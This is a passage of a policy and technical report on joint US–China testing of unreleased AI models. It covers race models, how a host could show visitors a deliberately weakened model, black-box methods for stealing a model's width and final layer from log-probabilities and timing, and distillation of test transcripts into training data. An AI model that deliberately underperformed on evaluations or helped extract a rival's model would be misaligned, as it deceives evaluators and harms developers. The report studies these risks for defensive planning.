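But governments also disclose on purpose. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, carrying agreed sensors of limited resolution. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own aircraft instead. The flights made each side's forces more predictable to the other. A country may also want rivals to know its strength so that they leave it alone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, suggest this as a reason for the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. Companies also reveal their progress on purpose. *Dynamic R&D Competition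 under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons from earlier research, including signalling strength and pushing cautious competitors out of the race.

The strongest argument for disclosure is that ignorance can lead people to overestimate their rivals. Guest and Williams think states are probably prone to this because their security services plan for the worst case. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the late 1950s as an example. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of them as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4, while they themselves had 40. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its buildup came after it learned the truth.

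Disclosure can also correct an underestimate, and this can start a race. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme, built six weapons between 1979 and 1990, and set off no race with its neighbours. Overestimates and underestimates both seem common in AI. Guest and Williams note that ChatGPT's abilities surprised many governments, which suggests that they had been underestimating the technology. A joint test at least lets states rely on measurements instead of boasts, which an informal dialogue can't do.

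### Two models of a race

Two formal models differ on whether more information makes a race safer. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival.

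Suppose every team knows the others' abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*, its chance of avoiding disaster. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also about the most it can expect as a payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It holds back if this payoff is at least as large as the first, which means *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

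If each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only when all its rivals are weak too. If nobody knows even their own ability, every team chooses the same level of safety, and risk is lowest. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with enmity at 1:

| μ (importance of ability compared with risk-taking) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
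|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Even in this model, openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. If enmity falls to 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when all teams know each other's abilities and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model there are two states, and luck also plays a part. A state whose score is *k*₁ beats a state whose score is *k*₂ with probability

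e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one above.

Information now has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are nearly level cut corners on safety to win. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so the first effect is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, the switch comes at about *m* = 6.

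Applying this to the United States and China requires knowing how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how predictable progress seems to the people racing. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942, British and American scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when they would have a bomb, and safety got less attention. For AI the evidence is mixed. METR's results imply that the length of software task a model can handle has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, a consistent pace that would point to high decisiveness. Hacking ability has been harder to predict. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was badly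 wrong. A test result could also make a race more decisive by showing the trailing side that an ability is within reach. The model leaves this out because it treats decisiveness as fixed.

In the basic versions of both models, information changes how much safety a team gives up, but it never helps the team find and fix a fault, which is the main reason for a joint test. Both models also assume that each side is a single, consistent player. Laggards may not behave as either model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and, as the title indicates, those who fell behind became more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead expect a state that finds itself far behind to compete less. If the experiment is a better guide, showing a rival how far behind it is could be dangerous even when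 the gap is wide. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that if firms doubt that their rivals are rational, they may race to disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no firm gains by changing course alone. A score does nothing to settle that doubt, though visitors might learn something from watching how the host reacts to a bad result.

### A host that shows a weaker model

All of this assumes that the visitors see the real model. A host might prefer to show them a weaker one, so that the rival relaxes or regulators at home don't intervene. It could train the model to fail certain tests or, more simply, limit the tokens, withhold a good scaffold, or supply an earlier version.

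AISI's experiments with token budgets showed that a small allowance can make a strong model look weak. The choice of version matters too. AISI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the version it tested first. A host could therefore have made the model look weaker by supplying the older version under the same name.

Visitors would struggle to detect this from scores. Ten attempts on each version can't reliably distinguish a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. They would need about 40 attempts on each to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference. Their own elicitation work would help if the model only lacked tools or tokens, but less if the host had trained it to fail.

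Exaggerating a model's capability is harder, because the model has to pass the test. A host could still secretly have people help the model, or train it on the visitors' tasks after seeing them in advance. Results can also be too high by accident. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models reach internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break in first. AISI reported the error but still calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than it measured, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

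A success is therefore better evidence than a failure, particularly when the host has a reason to want the model to fail. If the host later releases the model and it does much better than in the test, the visitors will have grounds for suspicion, although the host can say that it improved the model in the meantime. If the host never releases the model, the visitors cannot make this comparison.

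## Architecture hints: what answers, probabilities and timing say about how a model is built

Visitors can't always tell whether a host has shown them its best model, but they can collect clues about how the host built the one they are testing. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of similar layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers. Together they largely determine the number of parameters, or weights. Most commercial developers keep all three figures secret.

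### Why token probabilities reveal the width

After the last layer, the model holds a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width. To pick the next token it needs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It gets the scores by multiplying *h* by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each token and *d* columns:

*z* = *Wh*

A function called softmax then turns the scores *z* into probabilities.

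Each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but they all depend on the same *d* numbers. If testers send *n* different prompts and put the lists side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the *n* hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a sum of multiples of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and *W* has only *d* columns, so the rank of *Q* is at most *d* however many prompts the testers send. Once they have sent more than *d*, the rank is almost always exactly *d*.

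A toy model with five words and a width of two shows the effect:

| Word | Row of *W* | Prompt A, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt B, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt C, *h* = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| tree | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The testers see only the scores in the last three columns. For every word, the score under C equals the score under B minus the score under A. The scores under any fourth prompt would also be a combination of those under A and B, so the model has a width of two.

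Testers can't spot such a pattern by eye in a real model, so they compute the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far its columns spread in each independent direction. In the toy example, these are 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Rounding errors in a real model leave the later values tiny instead of zero, so testers look for the largest proportional drop from one value to the next. In a model of width 2,048, that drop comes after about the 2,048th value.

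Developers usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of scores. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score in a column, so testers can easily remove the difference by subtracting the column's average. Under prompt A, the scores and the log-probabilities both become −0.8, 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and −2.8.

### The 2024 extractions

Two teams published this method in March 2024, in Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. At the time, OpenAI showed customers the log-probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let them add a bias to the score of any token they chose. A large bias *B* on four tokens lifted those four into the top five beside the usual favourite. If *y* is a log-probability,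 *i* a boosted token and *R* the favourite, then

*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*

In the toy example, adding 10 to the score for "cat" under prompt A makes its log-probability 7 higher than that of "bird". Subtracting the 10 gives −3, the true difference between their scores of 1 and 4. Repeating this with other tokens recovers the whole column.

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed every width:

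| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The copies of *W* are exact only up to an unknown *d* × *d* transformation, which mixes the columns. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the last two widths.

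Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 outputs. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the count up. From that, they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token. Each guess adds uncertainty, and the parameter estimate doesn't follow from the mathematics.

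OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. Most providers now return only the log-probability of the token the model wrote and no longer accept a bias. Removing the probabilities alone would have been a weak defence, since Carlini and colleagues could also recover scores using only the bias, at a higher cost. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around the removal of the bias.

### What still works in 2026

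Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate a model's width in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They send strings of odd characters, such as emoji and Braille, that make the next token hard to predict, so the model's answers range over much of the vocabulary. They sample each prompt up to a million times, keep the tokens that appear under every prompt they retain, and analyse the log-probabilities of those tokens across those prompts. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four.

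The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. That is 2,000 times as many as the invented joint test at the start of this report would produce, and no host would overlook that volume. The largest model that Ellis and colleagues tried had 30 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the models a joint test would probably examine.

But a joint test may give visitors more than a paying customer gets. If the host returned the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, roughly 5,000 short prompts would reveal a width of 4,096. It could be enough for the host to score text the testers have written, which they need in order to measure the probability of a particular harmful answer. They could then request the probability of any token after any prompt and fill in the matrix one entry at a time. A block of 4,200 prompts by 4,200 tokens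 takes about 18 million requests. The host could make this harder by limiting requests, since 18 million is about 90 times the number of exchanges in the invented test. Scoring only long answers wouldn't prevent it, because the testers could keep every token except the last one the same.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest disguising the width by adding columns to *W* and feeding them random numbers. They made a small model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024. The host would have to keep the added noise small to avoid spoiling the testers' measurements.

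The host may have a reason to leave some of this channel open, since visitors could use it to check which model they are testing. Finlayson and colleagues found that the set of scores a model can produce works as a signature. One output from a small open model at a particular point in its training matched that version but not the one before or after it. Visitors with the same access could check that the host had not swapped models halfway through and, if the public service returned enough probabilities, that the released product was the version they had tested. This would help with a host that shows visitors a weaker model and later claims to have improved it.

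### Response times

Visitors need only text access and a clock to study timing. Ellis and colleagues send very long inputs and ask for very short answers, so that the model spends nearly all its time reading. They model the response time as

*T* ≈ α + β*L*ℓ²*d*

where *L* is the depth, ℓ is the length of the input, and α and β are constants that they fit on open models of known size. Comparing times for inputs of different lengths gives β*Ld*. Anyone who knows β and the width can then solve for the depth, and anyone who knows only β gets the product of depth and width.

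A model with width *d*, depth *L* and the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B has about 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*² parameters, where *V* is the vocabulary size. With a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the first term is about 1 billion and the second about 7 billion, which gives the 8 billion in the model's name.

This needs only about 10 million tokens, a twentieth of what the invented test would produce. But for models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about half on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct width. The constant β depends on the host's chips and software, and one family of Qwen models needed a different β from the others. A Chinese host might run its model on domestic chips for which American visitors have no comparison.

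Analysts have used cruder versions of this method before. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate relied on the model's speed, 100 to 150 tokens per second, and its price, $10 per million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti find that input token prices rise with the number of parameters, though the fit is only moderate. An unreleased model has no price yet, and its speed may be misleading because a host serving one small team will probably run the model differently from one serving millions of customers.

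Timing can reveal a model's type of design as well as its size. Many providers cache prompts, reusing the work done on one prompt when another starts the same way. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the differences in speed to find evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching, is a decoder-only transformer. In that design each token depends only on the tokens before it, so a shared beginning saves time even when the endings differ. Some providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that this makes response times depend on how predictable the text is, so visitors who noticed this pattern could suspect a draft model.

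Gu and colleagues found that seven providers shared their caches between customers. If a host did this in a joint test, visitors could guess prompts the host's staff had sent and look for a fast reply. Separate servers remove that risk. The host can also blur the other timing clues by holding each answer until the next ten-second mark. This would add an average of five seconds per turn, or about four minutes to a run of 50 turns.

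### Recall of rare facts

A model's knowledge of rare facts can also indicate its size. A model can work out many answers by reasoning, but it must have stored a fact such as the founding year of an obscure museum to recall it reliably. Researchers estimate that each parameter holds only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open models of known size on them. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the score. A five-point difference therefore implies about twice as many parameters, so a small scoring error can greatly change the size estimate.

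Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The forum post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* describes how two researchers reran the code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This inflated small models' scores. The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they corrected for both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li replied with estimates ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, depending on the choice of scoring and comparison models, and agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models.

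The revised paper gives a central estimate of 4.7 trillion, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It also puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about a quarter the size of Opus 4.5, an error Li attributes to the newer model refusing to answer more often. Visitors testing a version without safeguards might get fewer refusals, which would reduce that error.

Wrong answers may be more informative than right ones. If two models give the same wrong year for the same museum, they probably share weights or training. Li uses shared errors to distinguish models that developers trained further from models they trained afresh, and concludes that each version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was a substantial retraining. Visitors could put the same questions to an unreleased model and its predecessor and learn in an afternoon, from text answers alone, whether the host had improved an old model or built a new one.

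### Tokens, context limits and hardware

A tokeniser splits text into tokens. A host has to tell visitors how many tokens each request used, because they have a token budget. Visitors can tell whether the tokeniser has changed by sending unusual words and comparing the counts with those from the host's older models. A new tokeniser suggests that the host trained the model from scratch, because a model's weights fit one vocabulary. Knowing the vocabulary adds little to an estimate of the model's size, as Ellis and colleagues put its effect at typically less than 2 per cent of the total.

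Visitors also need to know the context limit, the longest input the model accepts. In the timing formula, an input ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long to read. If the time rises only tenfold, the host has probably found a way to process long texts with less computation. A competitor might care more about that than about the width. A low limit hides this and also stops the timing method from working, as happened with two IBM models that could not take long enough inputs. But the invented test needs room for 50,000 tokens per run, so a very low limit would rule out the long tasks that matter most for safety.

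Practical arrangements can also reveal a model's size. If the two sides agreed to run the model on neutral premises, the host would have to specify the machines. The model's parameters have to fit into the chips' memory, and Carlini and colleagues note that developers typically store each parameter in 4 or 8 bits. A machine with 2 terabytes of chip memory can therefore hold at most 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits, or 4 trillion at 4 bits. Outsiders already use similar reasoning. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a speculative forum post, starts from Anthropic's prices and an assumption about which Amazon chips run its models. A test plan that named the chips would make that assumption unnecessary.

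### Which access opens which channel

| Access level | What it adds for someone studying the design | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Token counts, response times, rare facts, shared mistakes | Use separate servers, blur the timing, limit questions unrelated to safety |
| Token probabilities | Width, the final layer, a signature of the exact version | Limit requests, add a little noise |
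| Version without safeguards | Fewer refusals, so a better estimate of size from rare facts | Keep general-knowledge questions to the ordinary version |
| Fine-tuning | Signs of which parts of the model the host's training service changes | Withhold token probabilities from fine-tuned versions |
| Weights | The whole design | Nothing |

The fine-tuning row is based on an untested suggestion by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could learn about a provider's fine-tuning service by checking whether the final layer changes. Reasoning traces reveal little about the model's design, although they may hint at how the host trained it.

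### What a competitor could do with the answers

Knowing the width of a rival's model is of very little use. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this knowledge doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. The main exception they mention is that the stolen layer might make other attacks on the model easier.

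The total number of parameters is more useful because it indicates what the model costs to run and whether an improvement came from size or better training. If a Chinese developer learned that a better American model was about the same size as its own, it would have less reason to use scarce chips on a larger model and more reason to look at its training. But it would need a better estimate than Li's, which is too imprecise to distinguish a model of 1 trillion parameters from one of 3 trillion.

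Size is also becoming a weaker guide to ability. Li cites earlier research which found that the ability packed into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion one from 2023 on tests of reasoning. The difference comes from better designs, training data and training recipes, including the scored tasks on which developers let models practise. Testers can learn almost nothing about the data, the recipe or the practice tasks from response times and a matrix of probabilities. A developer who only wants a width and depth that work can copy them from a strong open model, such as the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. As with test scores, a Chinese host that plans to publish its weights has less to lose here than an American host that keeps them private.

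An unfamiliar kind of design would be more useful to a rival than any of these numbers, and visitors might learn of it without measuring anything. Guest and Williams point out that explaining in detail how a developer audits its models could expose key facts about their architecture or training data, which might help others replicate them. This can happen whenever a test suits only one kind of model. Some models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. If a host asked visitors to check whether dangerous requests always reach the same experts, it would reveal that the model has experts, which would surprise nobody because the design is common. But if the host asked them to test some new form of long-term memory, a rival would learn that the idea works well enough to build into a leading model, which could save it months of failed trials.

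Guest and Williams think it may also be difficult to discuss safety problems found in an unreleased system without revealing some of its technical characteristics. If a fault comes from the new memory, the visitors can leave the memory out of their report, but then their own company won't learn where to look for the same fault in its models.

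## Distillation: turning test transcripts into training data

Knowing the size or design of a host's model helps a rival only a little, because the rival still has to train its own. Transcripts can provide some of the training data. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but doing it with a competitor's model is more contentious. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, according to a Reuters review carried by NDTV. The two countries disagree about how much Chinese developers have benefited from the practice.

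### From prompts to a student

The developers choose prompts in the areas where they want the student to improve, such as competition mathematics or repairing software. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows. Then they remove duplicates, garbled text, questions the student can already answer and, where they can check, wrong answers. Finally, they train the student to write the remaining answers when it sees the same prompts.

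Visiting testers do most of the work of distillation during an ordinary test. Their tasks serve as prompts, the transcripts contain the answers, and the scoring separates successes from failures. Their company only has to train a model on this data, which it can do at home after the test.

### Matching probabilities or matching text

Developers who can see the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match them. Hinton and colleagues framed distillation this way in 2015, as *KDFP* (2026) recounts. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a probability *p*(*v*), and the student gives it *q*(*v*). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

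KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

It is zero when the two models agree, and training adjusts the student's weights to make it smaller. Here is a toy case with three possible words after "The cat sat on the":

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
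| KL divergence from teacher | | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Developers who can see only text know that the teacher wrote "mat", but not how close it came to writing "sofa". They train the student to make the teacher's word more likely, by reducing −log *q*(mat). This is maximum likelihood training. Over many samples of the teacher's text, the average of this loss is

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

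*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, a measure of how varied its choices are. The student can't change it, so both objectives push the student towards the same probabilities. They differ in how much the student learns from each query. In the toy case, one query that returns the probabilities gives all three numbers, while someone reading text would need dozens of answers to estimate them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists training on full probabilities as the most data-efficient method for developers with unrestricted access to the teacher.

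Maximum likelihood training needs only text answers, which are available at the lowest access level. The KL objective needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or at least for the most likely tokens. It also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, or a way to translate between vocabularies, and rival companies' models usually have different tokenisers. Returning a few probabilities therefore adds less to the risk of distillation than a host might fear.

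In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that commercial agents don't return the probabilities this requires, so its method had to work from text. But a host that agrees to score text the visiting testers have written gives them most of what on-policy distillation needs.

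### The teacher as examiner

A strong model can also help a competitor without supplying any answers to copy. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks, requires both the tasks and a way of marking them. A strong model can mark essays and plans, which an ordinary program can't, by using a rubric (a list of marking criteria). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude models to mark work in this way. It also says that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks.

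*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an idea of how well this works. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded it according to rubrics and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as a teacher that returned only text. Qwen3-4B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 24 to 65 per cent. Its scores in science, health and following instructions each rose by less than two points.

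Visiting testers would have a good excuse to grade with the host's model, since there are 4,000 transcripts to read. The host can avoid this by asking them to use a different model. Testers would find it harder to disguise requests to grade the answers of a student model they were training, because those requests would have to arrive during the training and would have nothing to do with the test plan. A rubric is easier to take away, since testers can use it to grade new answers long after the test.

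### How few examples are enough

The *s1* experiment by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the most to lower expectations of how much data distillation needs. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer to each. After removing failed requests and badly formatted text, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. They then sampled 1,000 of these, spread over 50 subjects and weighted towards questions with long reasoning.

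They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 for Gemini, the teacher model. The score reached 56.7 when the researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned, for example by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop. Of the 1,000 examples, 53.6 per cent had correct answers. The researchers left the wrong ones in because they wanted the student model to learn a way of reasoning.

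Choosing the examples mattered more than having a lot of them:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7 |
| Varied, with no regard to difficulty | 1,000 | 26.7 |
| Random | 1,000 | 36.7 |
| Filtered for quality, difficulty and variety | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Everything | about 59,000 | 53.3 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the last two rows differ by one problem. Muennighoff and colleagues think a thousand examples are enough because the model was already trained on a great deal of reasoning, and the examples only activate it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same explanation. But a model of similar size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored higher, at 72.6 per cent.

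Two months earlier, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had done two separate experiments, described in *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the first, they trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on "tens of thousands" of examples from OpenAI's o1 series. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for its teacher, o1-mini. In the second, they tested whether training on long mathematical reasoning would improve a general Qwen model at other tasks. They selected about 5,000 answers that showed reflection and self-correction and translated them into Chinese, making 10,750 training examples in two languages. After training, the model's scores on two sets of general questions rose by 6 and 10 points. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge stayed flat or fell, in one case from 69 to 63 per cent.

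The s1 model solved more problems than the Shanghai model with less than half the parameters and far fewer training examples. One likely reason is that Gemini showed its reasoning while o1-mini showed only a summary, which the Shanghai team had to prompt it to expand, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024). The two teams also used different base models and filters, so visible reasoning can't explain the whole difference.

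On long tasks with software tools, imitating a stronger model provides only part of the possible gain. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model during training, through text alone. The full method combined reinforcement learning with training on what the student had learned from the stronger model, and the student scored 59.8 without help afterwards. Only imitating the answers produced with the stronger model's help gave 55.4, and using the student's own successes instead of the stronger model gave 52.1. The stronger model therefore added 7.7 points, and imitation alone captured a bit less than half of that. The gains carried over to programming and command-line tests outside the training set, where a 9-billion-parameter student came within 0.3 points of a larger model of the same generation.

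*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* also needed a strong teacher for its web agent, because the student had 4 billion parameters and models that small typically aren't competent enough to learn realistic web tasks from their own successes.

### Style without substance

Researchers were much more pessimistic about distillation a few years ago. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

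The imitators had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained imitator also used a list 81 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the untrained model. Its tone was authoritative in 98 per cent of answers, up from 57 per cent before training, but many of the answers were wrong.

The same researchers found that narrow imitation worked much better. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to short factual questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on a test of such questions from 20 to 27 per cent. ChatGPT scored 31, so this small dataset closed 7 of the 11 points between them. Training on the broad conversations had lowered the model's score to 15.

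Later results fit that pattern better than the paper's title suggests. The s1 examples were also narrow, and open developers have since built better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues advised. The biggest change in the data is that examples now contain pages of reasoning instead of a finished answer, so the student trains on the teacher's steps. Imitation still adds little factual knowledge, as the Shanghai team's knowledge scores show.

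Developers can also continue training a model with reinforcement learning after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation, reinforcement learning and distillation followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning usually beat distillation, and the combination beat both. Distillation widened the range of problems a student model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. The combined runs covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters. If the same holds for larger models, transcripts are more useful to a company that can afford reinforcement learning afterwards, as the leading Chinese developers can.

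### Would red-team transcripts be any use?

By volume, a joint test looks like a serious leak. The invented test has 4,000 transcripts, four times as many as the s1 set. Its 200,000 exchanges are double the 100,000 queries in an attack on Gemini that Google reported, according to Lawfare. They also exceed the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, the smallest of the three campaigns it described in February 2026, though the other two were far larger, at 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 13 million for MiniMax. The test's 200 million tokens are more than Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest experiment.

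These counts are a poor guide to quality. The invented test has only 400 different tasks, with ten attempts at each, while s1 could choose among 59,029 questions. The test tasks also cover whatever the two sides agreed was dangerous, which may not match what the visitors' company wants its next model to do.

Many of the transcripts might be refusals, particularly if the host leaves its safeguards on. Refusals are nearly worthless for making a model more capable, so a company would filter them out. If it kept them, it would probably get a more cautious model, which most hosts would welcome. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models copied ChatGPT's habit of avoiding toxic output.

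A successful attack might draw out a few paragraphs of pathogen advice, which are a security problem whether or not anyone trains on them but won't improve a product. A large set of working cyberattacks might make a model better at hacking, because distillation works best for narrow imitation. The visitors' company may have no other way to get them. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that safeguards on its Fable 5 model stopped a rival developer from using the model's answers to make its own model better at cybersecurity. A joint test of a version without safeguards would remove that obstacle.

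The most useful transcripts would be long agentic runs in which the model plans, writes code, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly targeted the same skills. If the model in the invented test succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, the visitors would have 1,200 successful runs of 50 exchanges each, already marked correct by the test's scoring. Even a run that ends in a break-in consists mostly of ordinary work that is useful in any software product, such as reading files, fixing scripts and deciding what to try next.

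Visible reasoning would make successful agentic runs better training text because it shows why the model chose each step. How much better is uncertain, because the experiments comparing full reasoning with summaries cover mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that their results extend to agentic work. A host could reasonably guard successful agentic runs with full reasoning most closely and be fairly relaxed about the rest of the record.

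### Hiding the reasoning

Replacing the full reasoning trace with a summary is a precaution that can seriously weaken a safety test, because the summary may leave out the sentence the testers were looking for.

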